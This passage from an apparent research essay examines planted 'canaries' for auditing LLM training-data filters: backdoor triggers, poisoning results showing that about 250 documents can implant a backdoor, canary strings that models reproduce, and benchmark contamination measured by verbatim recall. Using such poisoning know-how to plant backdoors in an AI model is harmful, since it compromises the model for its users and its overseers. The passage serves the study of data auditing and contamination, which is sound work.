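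The false biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used often raised their models' scores on WMDP. This is discouraging for any developers who hope that falsehoods about a hazardous subject would at least mislead attackers.

### A planted trigger is a backdoor

A developer who plants a backdoor trigger as a canary has put a real backdoor into the model. Attackers can plant backdoors too, and they need little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of malicious documents needed for a backdoor hardly changes as models and their training collections grow. According to Anthropic, which worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoors were simple, and it is unclear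 whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors.

This finding also gives reason to doubt that triggers are good stand-ins for knowledge. In *Hubble*, the same planted text left a weaker trace when the training set was larger, whereas these backdoors worked about equally well at every size. A model might therefore retain a trigger in conditions where it would barely retain a fact.

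A working trigger also doesn't show what share of the planted documents got past a filter. If a developer planted 1,000 and the filter removed three-quarters of them, the remaining 250 might still be enough to make the trigger work.

The developer can limit the harm by choosing a harmless response to the trigger. In the news experiment by Sommer and colleagues, for example, a trigger only made the model put an article in the wrong category, so an outsider who discovered it could do little with it. But anyone who later checked the model for backdoors would find a real one and have to take the developer's word for where it came from.

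### When a filter recognises the marks

A filter might catch canaries because of their marks, not their subject. If it caught only 900 of 1,000 real documents but recognised the mark on every canary, the plant-capture estimate of missed documents would be zero instead of 100.

If the people who build a filter know how to recognise the canaries, the result is weak evidence of how well the filter works, even if they act in good faith. Error seeding, as Cameron describes it, avoids this problem because someone adds the faults "without informing the testers".

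Canary strings are an extreme case because they are designed to be recognised. A developer who filters on them removes the marked documents but leaves unmarked copies of the same material.

Anthropic describes a similar case in its report on Claude Opus 4.5. To keep test questions out of the training data, the company removed documents that contained several exact questions and answers, overlapped heavily with longer tests, or carried either of two canary strings. Rephrased questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, still got through, along with official solutions and answers written by models. On one AIME problem, the model's working led to 60,671, but it gave the correct answer, 237.

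The AIME documents presumably carried no canary strings, since Anthropic then suggests adding them to tests and to models' answers in future. Even if Anthropic had removed every marked document, that success rate would not have shown how well it removed unmarked ones.

### What a reproduced canary string proves

Canary strings have also ended up in training data, even though they are meant to be filtered out. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that several models have reproduced the BIG-bench string, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The Claude Opus 4.5 result is puzzling because Anthropic reports that it filtered out training documents containing that string.

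People disagree about what this proves. The blog post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* treats the string as a sign that Google probably trained on a broad set of test data. Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company does not filter on canary strings. He said it looks for the test questions themselves, which should work with or without a string. If so, Gemini could have learned the string from a page that quotes it but contains no test questions, such as a blog post about evaluations.

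*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that Google's approach of searching for known questions is weaker than searching for canary strings, partly because it can miss tests Google did not think to exclude. Orr considers Google's approach stronger but would prefer to use both. Both could be right about filtering, since searching for questions catches copies that lack the string, and searching for strings catches tests that nobody listed. But a model's ability to reproduce the string shows only that it trained on some document containing it.

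Recall of the test material is much better evidence. A summary on jmason.ie, *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), reports that the base version of GPT-4 perfectly recalled large portions of code from four of 19 test tasks.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measures such recall in four recent base models, which have not been through the later stages of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, let it keep writing after it had answered, and counted the other test questions it wrote out. A question counted only if it was not in the prompt and the model reproduced it in full, with the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and copied a spelling mistake from one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9%.

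The method can produce false positives. All four models appeared to leak 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but the researchers note that a model can produce a match by altering the nearly identical sentence it was given. On other benchmarks, reproducing a question and its answer verbatim is strong evidence that the model was trained on the test material.

Once someone publishes a planted canary, later models can learn it from the web, so a positive result no longer shows that the planted document survived. Publication can also spoil unplanted controls, because a model may have been trained on them. For example, Heritage Pie now appears in a public paper, so it would be a poor canary for a new model trained on web text.

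### The deployed model or a twin

Developers can plant canaries in the model they intend to release or in a separate twin. Mitchell and colleagues advocate using the final model's own training run, so that the audit measures the model people will use and developers avoid the cost of training another. But they acknowledge that some developers could afford two runs with identical settings and plant canaries only in the model they don't release, so that the canaries can't affect the released one.

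The paired *Hubble* models are twins of this kind. Wei and colleagues trained both models in each pair on the same web text in nearly the same order, so the model without planted text can also serve as a control.

The main argument against training a twin is the cost. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on emails, and repeating that is cheap compared with pretraining a large commercial model again. A smaller twin would cost less but would be a poor substitute, because the larger *Hubble* models memorized the planted text from fewer copies.

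The other drawback is that the developer has to assume the canaries' survival rate in the twin applies to the released model. If the two training runs differ only in a tiny share of their data, this assumption probably introduces much less error than the difference between canaries and real knowledge. To test unlearning, the developer would also have to apply the same unlearning method to both models, and small differences between the runs might then matter more.

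Planting canaries in the deployed model seems reasonable when they are random secrets or facts about things that don't exist, because *Hubble* found no general loss in performance from much more planted text than a test would need. Triggers and false claims about real subjects are much safer in a twin, especially if the developer plans to release the deployed model's weights, because the developer can't remove a canary from copies that other people have downloaded. True hazardous facts would be risky even in a twin, and the developer would have to guard that twin as a dangerous model.
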